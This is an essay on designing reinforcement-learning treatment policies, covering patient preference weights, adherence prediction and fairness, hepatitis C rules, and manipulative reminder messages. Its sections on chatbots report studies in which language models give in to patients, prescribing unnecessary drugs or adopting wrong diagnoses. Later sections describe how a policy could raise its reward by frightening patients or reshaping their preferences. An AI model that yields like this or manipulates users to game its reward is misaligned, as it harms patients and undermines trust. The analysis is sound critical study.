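Zhong and Wang give the example of a student with epilepsy who lives in a city and is willing to give up driving for a treatment that leaves his mind clearer. After moving to the suburbs, he needs to drive and would accept more side effects to control his seizures. Illness can also change priorities, as when someone who has put up with nausea in the hope of a cure learns that one is no longer likely.

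A method that assumes fixed weights works poorly when a patient's preferences change. If her answers imply a weight of 0.9 in the first year and 0.3 in the second, the method may estimate a weight near 0.6, which is wrong for both years. APP-RL would estimate each year's weight separately and could move her from A to B.

Patients can't always change treatment. If A and B were operations, A would give her 76 points in the first year and 52 in the second, and B would give her 61 and 67, so both would total 128. If the reward used her first-year weight for both years, the totals would be 152 for A and 122 for B, and the policy would recommend A by a margin of 30 points. For treatments that are hard to reverse, the designer therefore needs a forecast of what patients will want later. Old records can supply one only if they include earlier patients' answers to the same questions at more than one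 time.

Treatment may also affect what the patient wants. In Zhong and Wang's two-stage simulation, preferences at the second stage depended on how well the first stage had gone. This is more than a statistical problem, because a policy trained on such data could raise its reward by changing patients' priorities.

APP-RL needs a new questionnaire at every stage to keep the weights up to date, and Zhong and Wang acknowledge that the questionnaires and the calculations that follow are slow and laborious. For a woman with diabetes who visits the clinic every three months, it may be enough to ask about the one trade-off that would change her next prescription.

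## Should comfort and preferences count in their own right, and when should they give way?

Every method for estimating a preference weight assumes that the patient's preferences belong in the reward. A designer could instead reward the policy for health alone and leave the patient and her doctor to weigh everything else. The designer could also use comfort and preferences only to predict which treatments the patient will take.

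### A patient who takes whatever she is given

One argument for rewarding health alone is that medicine exists to improve health. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, argue that promoting human health should come first in the design of medical AI. Doctors can also check a prediction about survival against trial results, but no trial can show how much nausea is worth accepting for an extra month of life.

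If a policy uses comfort only as a predictor, comfort changes a recommendation only when it changes the expected health outcome, so nobody has to decide how much nausea is acceptable. The remark by Riachi and colleagues that comfort may matter because it correlates with compliance fits this approach most naturally.

The argument for counting preferences in the reward is that the same health outcome can be worth more to one patient than to another. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine two equally ill cancer patients, Hal and Sal, who have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give each of them another six months, but with a lot of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs and has nothing to wait for. Sal's daughter is due to give birth in six months, and Sal wants to be there. Chemotherapy plausibly benefits Sal and not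 Hal, even though it would have the same physical effect on both.

These approaches can favor different drugs for a patient who would take either one 90% of the time. Suppose drug X gives her 10 points of health but causes discomfort that she would give up 5 points of health to avoid. Drug Y gives her 6 points and causes no discomfort.

| What the policy counts | Drug X | Drug Y | Recommendation |
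|---|---|---|---|
| Health alone | 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | X |
| Health, with comfort used to predict adherence | 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | X |
| Health minus discomfort | 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 4.5 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | Y |

Using comfort as a predictor makes no difference here, because her discomfort doesn't stop her from taking the drug. Another patient who minds X just as much but takes it only 40% of the time would get Y, since X would be worth only 4.0 to her. It is hard to defend a policy that spares the patient who skips her tablets but gives the unpleasant drug to the one who puts up with it, if their discomfort is the same.

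The problem is worse where someone else controls the dose. A sedated patient in intensive care gets whatever the drip delivers, and a patient can't skip a six-monthly injection once a nurse has given it. An objective that includes comfort only for its effect on adherence therefore gives no weight to these patients' comfort.

A reward based on health alone can still account for discomfort that is a symptom, such as nausea. A health score that included nausea would give X 5 points and Y 6. But it would not account for Sal's reason for wanting chemotherapy, which is not a fact about her health, or for a patient's inability to take time off work for twice-weekly therapy.

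### Does a fixed goal bring back paternalism?

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that medical AI with fixed goals could return medicine to the days when doctors decided what was best for their patients. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into those it recommended, those to consider and those it did not recommend. By her account, it ranked treatments by how well they extended life, regardless of what the individual patient wanted.

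McDougall also thought that such a ranking hides the value judgement it contains. Di Nucci's *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* quotes her warning of a danger "that the computer is seen as figuring out the right answer". She wanted "value-flexible" systems, whose rankings would start from each patient's values. She argued that discussing those values only after the computer has produced its list would be a step backwards for patient autonomy.

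Di Nucci replies that nothing prevents a learning program from using patients' values, and that it may do so better than an overworked oncologist. He also separates advice from decisions, arguing that respect for autonomy requires the patient to take part in the decision but not in preparing the evidence for it. He ends with the opposite worry to McDougall's, that including the patient's point of view might make the advice opaque and "not purely medical".

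This last worry is serious. If a program shows that drug X is worth 10 points of health, the patient can weigh that against her own dislike of nausea. If it shows only a combined score of 5, she and her doctor can't tell whether the drug is weak or the program subtracted points for an assumed dislike of nausea.

The remedy is to show health and comfort separately, but Watson produced a ranking instead. Any ranking of cancer treatments has to weigh length of life against side effects, so one that ignores the patient's values relies on the designers' values. The problem grows when treatment involves several decisions. The expected return from today's drug depends on the patient's later choices, and a program that rewards health alone calculates that return as if she will always choose the drug that is best for her health.

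McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, answered that she was not predicting an apocalypse, and that systems like Watson create both risks and opportunities for shared decisions. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, made the dispute easier to test by distinguishing two kinds of autonomy. They argue that how Watson presents its results may affect a patient's decisional autonomy, roughly her ability to reach her own decision, and that how it produces its knowledge may affect her practical autonomy, her ability to act on that decision.

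To measure the effect, they borrow value-congruence from research on decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help patients choose between treatments. Value-congruence is how well a patient's choice matches her values. A hospital could compare this match with and without the system. If patients who cared most about comfort ended up on harsh chemotherapy more often when their doctors used Watson, that would be evidence for McDougall's worry.

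### What the patient is owed besides a matching goal

Muralidharan and colleagues think even a value-flexible system would leave something out. They imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live to see her granddaughter born in about six months. A program trained to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, which weight each year of life by its quality, recommends palliative care, and her doctor can't explain the recommendation to her.

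The program's goal differs from Alice's, but its advice may still be right for her. It may have predicted that chemotherapy would cause her more pain than she could bear, or that she would die before the birth even with treatment. Her doctor can't tell whether the advice is right for her by comparing the two goals, so either accepting or rejecting it would be a guess.

They conclude that doctors owe patients an explanation of how a treatment fits their values. A doctor who tells a patient to trust him because he has known her for thirty years is still making the decision for her, even if he is right and she has good reason to believe him.

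They also doubt that a program could ever hold enough information about each patient. A questionnaire that covered every event like a granddaughter's birth would take too long to fill in, and a shorter one would miss some of these events. They propose adding a second program that writes out reasons that could justify the recommendation. For Alice, the reasons might be that chemotherapy would extend her life by only six months and make those months moderately worse. She could reply that six months is what she wants, and choose chemotherapy.

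These reasons don't have to be the ones that produced the recommendation. Muralidharan and colleagues accept this because they judge the reasons by whether they are sound for this patient. But a language model can also write a plausible case for bad advice, so the doctor would have to check every factual claim. Patients may also find a fluent argument harder to question than a bare score.

Explanation may also improve adherence. Muralidharan and colleagues cite evidence that patients who share in a decision are more likely to follow the plan. If so, taking preferences seriously raises adherence even when the policy isn't rewarded for it.

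### When the patient's wishes harm other people

A patient whose nose is blocked and painful because of a virus may feel better for having an antibiotic prescription, even though antibiotics don't work against viruses. Unnecessary use helps resistant bacteria spread. Suppose the prescription gives her 2 points of reassurance, the side effects take away 1 point, and the added resistance harms other people by 3 points in total. The reward for prescribing would be +1 if it were based only on her preferences, but −2 if it included the harm to others.

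The designers have to add the missing 3 points themselves, as a penalty or a rule, because they reflect harm to strangers. Neither her medical record nor more careful questions about her own priorities will reveal them.

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models playing a doctor would prescribe antibiotics in a case like this. Another model played a 35-year-old who had had facial pain and congestion for eight days and kept asking for antibiotics through ten exchanges. The guideline in the doctor's instructions reserved antibiotics for symptoms that last at least ten days, are severe, or get worse after improving. Across 19 models, the doctor agreed to prescribe in 37.9% of these conversations. Simulated patients who asked for an unnecessary head scan got one in 44.0% of conversations, and those who asked for opioids for back pain got them in 27.2%.

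Patients who cited studies succeeded about as often as those who were frightened or simply persistent. Results varied much more between models. Two models never granted any of the three requests, and one always granted them all. GPT-5 never prescribed the antibiotics or opioids but ordered the scan 52% of the time. Peng and colleagues ran these tests in October 2025, so the averages are a poor guide to current systems. The differences between models still show that writing a guideline into a program's instructions doesn't ensure that the program will follow it when a patient objects.

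### Satisfied patients and mortality

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known evidence against using patient satisfaction, which health services already measure, as a reward. It used a national American survey of 51,946 adults, with data on deaths for 36,428 of them over an average of 3.9 years. After adjustment, the most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). They also had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, and their drugs cost 9.1% more.

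Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments of little benefit, some of which do harm. They cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute back pain. That finding may matter more to a policy's designer than the finding about deaths, because it concerns what happens when satisfaction becomes the reward.

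The link with mortality is much less certain. In a commentary published with *The Cost of Satisfaction* and quoted in the forum post *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, Brenda Sirovich found it troubling that the excess in deaths among satisfied patients was so much larger than the excess in anything more immediate, such as hospital admissions. If extra treatment were killing these patients, one would expect a large difference in treatment too. Other critics pointed to studies in which satisfied patients had better outcomes, including lower death rates in hospital.

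Very ill people may depend more on their doctors and so rate them more highly, which could explain the association. Fenton and colleagues tested this by leaving out patients who rated their own health as poor and had at least three chronic diseases. The association became stronger, with a 44% higher risk of death among more satisfied patients. That counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but it can't rule out other differences between satisfied and dissatisfied people.

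The survey also didn't measure whether patients got what they wanted. Four of its five questions were about whether doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time. Fenton and colleagues cite studies in which doctors kept patients satisfied by addressing their concerns instead of granting their requests. The study therefore gives a designer some reason not to reward satisfaction scores, but very little reason to leave a patient's considered trade-off between relief and side effects out of the objective.

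### Chatbots that agree with the patient

Language models are the closest existing example of programs trained to please their users. Developers tune these models partly on human ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree with users sycophancy.

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models for false medical information that treated one drug as two. For example, a request might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. GPT-4 and two related models complied with all 50 requests, even though they could match the drugs' names correctly. When told that they could refuse and should first recall the facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason 94% of the time. Those models are now old, but the improvement suggests that they failed because of how they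 weighed helpfulness against accuracy, not because they lacked knowledge.

Newer models give in less often on plain factual questions. In 1.2 million trials of five models, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found that the models endorsed a false claim in the user's first message 2.5% of the time. When the user raised the claim only after a correct answer, the models abandoned that answer 7.0% of the time. The odds of abandoning a correct answer were 2.6 times as high for users who said they were physicians as for laypeople, so doctors might still sway a system too easily even if their patients can't.

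Diagnosis leaves more room for doubt. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient insisted on a diagnosis over three further messages without adding any symptoms. The models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The rate was 43.0% when patients said that they had a rare disease and that doctors had long dismissed them.

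The two newest consumer models did better. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 still adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient suggested an invented disease, Luna rarely accepted it but changed its leading diagnosis in 24.0% of conversations, mostly to something the patient hadn't suggested. Disagreement alone seems to be enough to make some models change their diagnosis, whatever the patient believes.

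None of these chatbots was choosing treatments with a preference weight, and most of the failures concern facts rather than values. They show why a policy needs to handle facts and values differently. The patient can set the weights in the reward, but only evidence should change the predicted outcomes of each treatment. Evidence includes her report that a drug made her sick or a symptom she forgot to mention earlier, but not her repeating for the third time that she has a rare disease.

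### Mistaken wishes, refusals and demands

Even a strong preference can rest on a false belief. Manoranjan and colleagues describe Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia whose chatbot convinced him in 2025 that he had a rare complication. He refused the treatment his oncologist recommended because he believed it would make the complication worse. His son asked two doctors who had written a study the chatbot cited, and both contradicted the chatbot. Riley changed his mind too late and died of the cancer. A program that treated his refusal as evidence that he cared little about survival would have been wrong about his preferences.

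Other wishes conflict with what the person wants from treatment. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may fear that she caught HIV from a door handle and ask a chatbot for reassurance. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* warns that a soothing answer that accepts her view of the threat can reinforce the fear that treatment is meant to remove. Such an answer would score well on comfort that evening, but it would work against the goal that brought her to a therapist.

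A designer can reasonably ask whether the patient would still want the same thing once she knew the relevant facts and the moment had passed. Her preference isn't mistaken just because her doctor disagrees with it. Alice understands what chemotherapy involves, and her wish to see her granddaughter is well informed. She might still change her mind if the pain turned out to be severe, so the clinic should ask her again.

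Refusing a treatment is different from demanding one. A refusal concerns what other people may do to the patient's body. Doctors generally have to respect it if she can understand the decision, even when they think she is wrong, though they should still correct any false belief behind it. A patient who demands a treatment wants the doctor to act, often at other people's expense. The Council of Europe's *Emergent challenges in the doctor-patient relationship* warns that putting autonomy above everything else risks reducing the doctor to "a mere service-provider".

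A policy can treat refusals and demands differently. If a patient refuses injections, the policy removes them from the options, however highly they score. If she demands antibiotics, her wish can affect the choice between medically acceptable treatments but can't add an unacceptable one. Infectious disease complicates this, because refusing tuberculosis treatment also endangers other people.

### Counting comfort twice

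Discomfort that makes a patient skip doses already lowers the value of recommending a drug. Subtracting it from the reward as well might seem to penalise the drug twice. If $d$ is the discomfort she feels when she takes the drug, the value of recommending it is

$$V = p(d)\cdot(g-d)$$

Here $d$ appears twice because it makes her less likely to take the drug and also makes the drug less worth taking. If she takes X 40% of the time, recommending it is worth 0.4 × (10 − 5) = 2.0, and both reductions are correct.

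If the designer subtracts the full discomfort whether or not the patient takes the drug, the result is 0.4 × 10 − 5 = −1.0, which wrongly makes X look worse than no treatment. A patient who gives up after two weeks of nausea has still felt some of it, so the discomfort subtracted should depend on the doses she took, not on whether she finished the course.

Subtracting points for discomfort a second time is also an error if the health score already includes it. Suppose the 10 points for X come from a quality-of-life questionnaire that asks about nausea. For the patient who takes every drug 90% of the time, X is then worth 9.0. Subtracting another 5 points from the original 10 would cut this to 4.5, and the policy would wrongly switch her to Y. Quality-adjusted life-years carry the same risk, since they usually count pain and discomfort.

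Adherence can also be counted twice, because expected health gains already reflect missed doses. If a patient would take drug X 60% of the time and drug Y 90% of the time, and the expected health gains are 6.0 for X and 5.4 for Y, adding a bonus of 5 points for taking the drug raises the scores to 9.0 and 9.9. Y then scores higher, even though X is expected to improve the patient's health more.

Discomfort can also come from the illness. Riachi and colleagues describe a sepsis policy whose reward penalised high organ-failure scores, and which recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. One explanation is that these patients had high scores and nearly always got aggressive treatment, so the records linked that treatment to low rewards and contained almost no examples of what happened without it. A penalty for nausea could similarly lead a policy to avoid a cancer drug if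 the patients who get it are already nauseous from the cancer. The designer needs to estimate how much nausea the drug adds.

One design for the planned ADAPT exercise trial rewards the policy for changes in the app's usefulness. Rewarding changes in comfort the same way would suit a designer who wants comfort only as an early sign of later health, but not one who thinks comfort matters in itself. The penalty when a patient's comfort falls and the reward when it recovers would largely cancel out, so a month of nausea would count for little once it ended.

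### A weight, a limit or a list

Designers can give preferences a weight in the reward, set a fixed clinical limit that no preference can override, or let the patient choose from a short list. *Collaborative AI for precision neurorehabilitation* (Liew, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining weights and limits for people recovering from conditions such as stroke. The patient and clinician would agree on goals, which would become the reward. They could set "hard" constraints, such as a maximum amount of practice every two weeks, and "soft" ones by changing the reward's weights. The program would then recalculate the plan and show them the likely results. The large datasets this needs don't exist yet.

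Giving a patient's preferences a weight in the reward works well for trade-offs within her own life, because a stronger dislike of nausea should count for more. It works badly when the harm falls on someone else. If the reward subtracts 8 points for an unnecessary antibiotic, a patient whose wish for it scores 10 will get it. Even if 8 points is an accurate estimate of the harm, other people bear that harm for her benefit. She also has a reason to exaggerate how much she wants the drug.

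A fixed limit avoids that bargain, but it can treat nearly identical cases differently. A ten-day rule for sinusitis separates day nine from day ten, though the patient's chance of having a bacterial infection has hardly changed. A limit on the patient's own discomfort would be worse, because Sal could not have the chemotherapy she wants. Limits are easier to justify when a treatment has no real benefit or endangers other people.

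The limit also has to be enforced outside the conversation. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, it was only an instruction, and many models broke it. Patients would find it harder to get around software that excluded antibiotics from the options until a doctor confirmed one of the guideline's criteria, although they could still claim that their symptoms had lasted ten days.

A short list of treatments, like those produced by the set-valued rules for schizophrenia drugs, lets patients use reasons that nobody entered into the program. Alice doesn't need a questionnaire with a question about granddaughters if she can see how long each treatment is likely to extend her life and how it will probably make her feel. But choosing takes time, and some frightened or exhausted patients would rather have a recommendation. The order and wording of the list can also influence what patients choose.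 Offering a choice doesn't suit an app that decides twice a day whether to send a message, because asking each time would bother patients more than the messages would.

| Design | Choosing between X and Y for the patient who takes everything | Request for antibiotics against a virus | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the reward | Recommends Y if she counts the full 5 points of discomfort | Grants it if her wish outweighs the penalty | A strong enough wish can override harm to others |
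| Fixed clinical limit | Leaves both available, so something else must decide | Refuses it | Treats borderline cases alike |
| Short list | Shows both, with health and discomfort separate | Refuses it only if a limit has already removed antibiotics | Takes time and depends on presentation |

The designs can be combined if the limits are applied first. For the woman with type 2 diabetes, the program could rule out any drug that is unsafe for her kidneys, and injections if she has refused them. She and her doctor could then compare the expected fall in blood sugar and the chance of nausea for each remaining drug, and choose one. For small repeated decisions, such as how often to send her reminders, the program could use a weight based on her earlier answers, and she could change the weight whenever the reminders became a nuisance.

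## Is it fair to act on predicted compliance, or to influence patients so that they comply?

A policy that correctly predicts a patient won't take drug X may end up giving her a weaker drug because she is poor. Suppose patients must collect X from a pharmacy every week, and half of them have no easy way to get there. Those patients take X 40% of the time, and the others take it 80% of the time. Drug Y requires only one trip every three months, so everyone takes it 90% of the time. X is still worth 10 points of health and Y 6.

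| Policy | Gain, pharmacy easy to reach | Gain, pharmacy hard to reach | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X for everyone | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| X or Y, depending on predicted adherence | 8.0 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| X for everyone, with free delivery where needed | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |

Giving everyone the same drug produces the largest gap in health. Acting on predicted adherence narrows the gap, but only by treating the two groups differently. Zhao notes that equal actions, equal opportunities, equal benefits and equal health outcomes require different policies, and asks researchers to state which kind of equality they have chosen.

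Some individuals also lose out in ways the averages don't show. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients who live far from the pharmacy would take every dose of either drug. Each of them would gain 10 points from X, but the policy gives them Y, and they gain only 6. They each lose 4 points because of what other patients in their situation tend to do, and they may never be told.

### How well do doctors predict adherence?

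Doctors already make these predictions, but only somewhat better than chance. Meddings, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Physician assessments of medication adherence and decisions to intensify medications*, studied 1,064 American veterans with diabetes and high blood pressure. Pharmacy records showed that 211 of them had lacked blood-pressure medicine for at least 20% of the previous year. Their clinicians could have looked up the same records, but suspected serious nonadherence in only 79 of the 211. They also suspected it in 179 patients without such gaps. About 31% of the patients they suspected had gaps this large, compared with 16% of the rest.

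Many of the errors doctors make in judging adherence are overestimates. *Adherence to oral second-generation antipsychotic medications* compared doctors' ratings with insurance claims for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Of the 114 patients whose claims showed low or moderate adherence, doctors rated 82 as highly adherent.

The errors also differ by race. In the veterans' study, clinicians rated non-white patients as less adherent than white patients with similar refill records, blood pressure and age (average scores of 4.92 and 4.07 on a scale from 2 to 10, where 10 is the worst adherence). These ratings seem to have had little effect on treatment, since clinicians strengthened the medication of 44% of the patients they suspected of poor adherence and 42% of the others. A policy that acted on the same scores would prescribe differently for white and non-white patients with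 similar records.

*The effect of patient race and socio-economic status on physicians' perceptions* (2000), by van Ryn and Burke, used surveys from 193 doctors about 618 meetings with patients who had just had a heart scan. The patient's race was associated with whether the doctor expected the patient to follow advice, after adjustment for factors such as age and severity of illness. In another American survey, 495 doctors read invented cases of people with HIV. The doctors predicted worse adherence from African American men and former injection drug users, and these predictions influenced whether the doctors would start treatment.

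The evidence on race is mixed. Participants in an experiment in *The role of stereotypical information on medical judgements* rated a Black patient as more compliant than a white one on average, but rated the Black patient lower when the source of his infection fitted a stereotype.

Assumptions about drug use and housing seem to affect treatment more directly. Most of the doctors surveyed for *Impact of medical and nonmedical factors on physician decision making* counted homelessness, heavy drinking and injection drug use against starting HIV treatment. In *Provider Implicit Bias in Prescribing HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis (PrEP)*, clinicians expected people who inject drugs to be worse at taking pills that prevent HIV, and those with lower expectations were less willing to prescribe the pills.

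A learned predictor could be more accurate than these doctors because it would learn from refills rather than impressions, but accuracy doesn't remove the problem. *Predicting poor adherence to antiretroviral therapy among treatment-naïve veterans* reports that African American and poorer veterans had lower adherence with every type of HIV drug regimen. Even a program with no prejudice could learn this pattern and give weaker drugs to the same groups whose adherence doctors underestimate.

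Acting on predicted compliance could also lead a program to keep giving the same patients less support. Zhao warns that giving a group fewer resources can reduce its measured benefit, which then seems to justify giving it even less. Suppose a clinic phones only the patients whose adherence is likely to improve. The others miss more doses, and the next version of the program learns to predict poor adherence for them.

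### What happened with hepatitis C

Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, restricted hepatitis C treatment partly on the basis of predicted compliance. Since 2014, an 8-to-12-week course of tablets has been able to cure more than 95% of people with the disease, but a course first cost $84,000 or more. According to *Medicaid Expansion and Restriction Policies for Hepatitis C Treatment* (Furukawa, Ingber and colleagues, 2024), the restrictions were meant to prioritise the sickest patients, those most likely to complete treatment and those with a specialist involved. In 2014, 38 of the 40 states (counting Washington, DC) with known policies had a rule about alcohol or drug use, and many required 6 to 12 months of sobriety.

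Furukawa and colleagues counted 381,373 Medicaid patients who started the drugs between 2014 and 2021. In states that required 6 to 12 months of sobriety, 38.3 people per 100,000 members started treatment each year, compared with 113.5 in states with no such rule. Part of that difference arose because states relaxed several rules during those years. After adjustment, the 6-to-12-month rule was associated with a 35% lower treatment rate, while a rule of one to five months made no clear difference.

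The rules seem to have saved money by leaving people untreated. The number of people treated fell, which would not have happened if the supply of drugs had been fixed and the rules had only moved courses of treatment to reliable patients. A patient quoted in *Opportunities and Challenges*, a study of people in treatment for opioid addiction in Arizona, said their infection was bad enough to qualify, "but my sobriety wasn't high enough". The patient became discouraged and stopped trying. They later went two months without drugs or alcohol, but that wasn't enough either.

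Later evidence on cure rates gives little support to the prediction behind these rules. *Directly Acting Antiviral-Based Treatment for HCV-Infected Persons Who Inject Drugs* describes a cohort of 520 people, of whom 97.9% were cured. *Overreporting of adherence to hepatitis C direct-acting antiviral therapy* (Lopes, Pericot-Valverde and colleagues, 2024) analysed 493 Americans who had recently injected drugs and had support with their treatment. They took 76% of their doses on average, as measured by electronic packs, though they reported taking 95%. By my calculation from the paper's figures, about 93% were cured.

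This matters for any policy that multiplies a drug's benefit by predicted adherence. If the benefit were proportional to the doses taken, as Langevin assumes, and full adherence cured 95% of patients, taking 76% of doses would cure only about 72%. The formula would have underrated the treatment for the people whom the sobriety rules excluded. But the real cure rate is probably somewhat below 93%, because the analysis left out people whose final result was unknown, and those of them with adherence data had taken fewer doses.

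Missed doses can still matter a great deal. In a Thai programme described in *Community-based integrated care for HIV, viral hepatitis and sexually transmitted infections, Thailand*, poor adherence was associated with 94% lower odds of a cure. Current drug users had worse results than former users, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for adherence and other factors. Drug use could lower the chance of a cure, mainly by reducing adherence, but a drug user who takes the tablets can expect much the same result as anyone else.

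The law has also restricted such rules. Alabama's Medicaid programme used to refuse hepatitis C drugs to anyone who had used alcohol or illegal drugs in the previous six months. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Medicaid* describes a December 2022 settlement under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bars discrimination against disabled people, including many with addictions. Alabama withdrew the rule. In January 2024 the federal government wrote to every state's Medicaid programme urging compliance with the same law, according to *Medicaid Patients Win* by CHLPI, a Harvard health-law centre that helped bring the Alabama complaint. Six states still had restrictions based on substance use at the end of 2025, according to CHLPI's *2025 State of Hep C Medicaid Access Report Cards Show Policy Gains* (2026).

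### Help before a weaker drug

One argument for giving a patient the treatment she will manage to take is that a drug can't help her if she doesn't take it. Missed doses of HIV drugs can also do harm. Sullivan, Campsmith and colleagues (2007), in *Patient and Regimen Characteristics Associated with Self-Reported Nonadherence to Antiretroviral Therapy*, warn that they can make treatment fail and raise the risk of resistance. A resistant virus limits the patient's later options and can spread to others. Charlton, Ambler and colleagues (2024), in *Physician attitudes towards anti‐retroviral therapy adherence and unmet treatment needs*, report that 85% of 270 HIV doctors considered poor adherence the main driver of multidrug-resistant strains, though the survey measured only opinion.

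These arguments justify paying attention to adherence, but they don't show that clinics should withhold the better drug. A clinic in Vienna made nearly the opposite choice from Alabama's. *Directly observed therapy at opioid substitution facilities using sofosbuvir/velpatasvir* (Schmidbauer, Schwarz and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team there judged which hepatitis C patients would struggle to take their tablets, considering past adherence, current injecting, housing, work and relationships. The team gave the 122 patients it had doubts about the same drug as everyone else, but handed it out with the methadone or similar medicine they already collected. On most days, staff watched them take both.

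Of the 110 patients whose results the clinic could check, 109 were cured. Even if treatment failed in all 12 of the others, the cure rate was 89%. Nobody randomised the patients, so we can't tell how many would have been cured without supervision. But the design limits the harm from a wrong prediction, because a reliable patient whom the Vienna team misjudged still got her tablet and just had to take it in front of a pharmacist. Reliable patients who were misjudged in Alabama went without a cure.

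A policy's designer can add actions that help patients adhere, such as delivery, free transport, supervised doses or a simpler regimen, so that the clinic can weigh the extra health against the price. Simpler regimens may help because, in the study of veterans with HIV, adherence was lowest with the drugs that involved the most pills and side effects.

When help with adherence isn't available or doesn't work, the weaker drug can be the better recommendation, provided the policy relies on the patient's own history where possible and her doctor tells her that a stronger drug exists and why the policy didn't recommend it.

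### Messages that work

A policy can try to change the patient's behavior instead of the drug. In REINFORCE, a trial of learned text messages in diabetes, Lauffenburger and colleagues found that patients took 81% of their doses on days with a warning, 76% on days with a text about the benefits, and 91% on days with a report of their recent adherence.

These differences don't show which messages worked, because the policy chose whom to send them to. For example, it may have sent texts about good records mainly to patients who already had them. Warnings, which appeal to fear, became less common during the trial, while positive texts and mentions of loved ones became more common. Of the 29 patients who got texts, 16 responded about equally to every kind.

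Even so, a reward based on doses would not stop such a policy from using fear if fear worked. Suppose a daily text about amputation raises a patient's chance of taking a drug from 70% to 80%, and the drug would improve her health by 5 points. The text then raises her expected health by 0.5 points. If the worry is as bad for her as losing 1 point of health, she is worse off overall, yet a policy rewarded for adherence would send the text, and so would one rewarded only for physical health.

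Persuasion gives a person reasons to weigh, whereas manipulation bypasses her judgement. A warning that uncontrolled diabetes can damage eyesight is true and relevant, and a patient may well want to hear it. The same warning is harder to defend if the program sends it every evening because she panics easily, or if her next dose barely affects the risk. Mentioning her daughter may remind her why she wants to stay well, but it would be a lie to tell her that her daughter is disappointed in her when nobody has asked the daughter.

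People usually identify manipulation partly by the manipulator's intentions, which is hard to do with a learned policy. The clinicians who wrote the messages may have approved each one, and no person decided to frighten a given patient. Any manipulation would be in how the policy selects messages for each patient. Reviewing the messages one at a time would miss it, so a clinic also needs to check who gets which messages and how often. A practical test is whether the patient would object if she learned why the policy had selected a message for her.

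### What patients should agree to

General consent to "text reminders" doesn't cover a program that experiments with emotional appeals. A patient should know:

- that the program varies its messages to find out what changes her behaviour, and what result it is trying to increase
- which kinds of appeal it may use, with a way to rule out fear or any mention of her family
- what the pill bottle records, who can see the record, and whether an insurer or employer could get it
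- that she can stop the messages or the monitoring without losing her treatment

Patients should be asked separately for consent to monitoring, because it can reveal things they chose not to tell their doctors. In a study by Lopes and colleagues, people overstated their adherence by 19 percentage points on average. An accurate record could help a nurse offer support, but it could also be used against the patient. At the end of 2025, 12 states restricted repeat treatment for hepatitis C under Medicaid, and an insurer might use a record of missed doses to refuse a second course.

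Consent also needs renewing, since the program's messages may be quite different in the sixth month from those in the first. Zhao recommends that researchers report, as part of the policy itself, the limits on how often a system may contact people and the probabilities it uses to randomise messages. Patients could get the same information in simpler words.

### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability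 or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is involved.

A text that uses guilt to get a patient to take a beneficial drug would probably be legal, because it is unlikely to cause her significant harm. A policy that frightened patients into continuing a drug that was injuring them could fall under the ban. Good intentions alone wouldn't exempt it, because the Act applies to techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. Under the Act's preamble, the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy or physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards and rules such as those on explicit consent.

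European data protection law also applies, because a record of when someone takes her tablets is health data. An organisation can use it only with explicit consent or on another specific legal ground, such as providing care. A message that is legal under both laws may still be unethical.

### Making patients want less

Rewarding the policy for satisfying the patient's preferences would not necessarily avoid these problems, because the policy can satisfy them either by giving her what she wants or by getting her to want what she already has.

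Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem mathematically. They add a variable, $\theta$, for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. It determines how she judges what happens, and the program's actions can change it:

$$\text{reward} = R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad (s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

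The obvious objective adds up the person's satisfaction at each moment, judged by her state of mind at that moment:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

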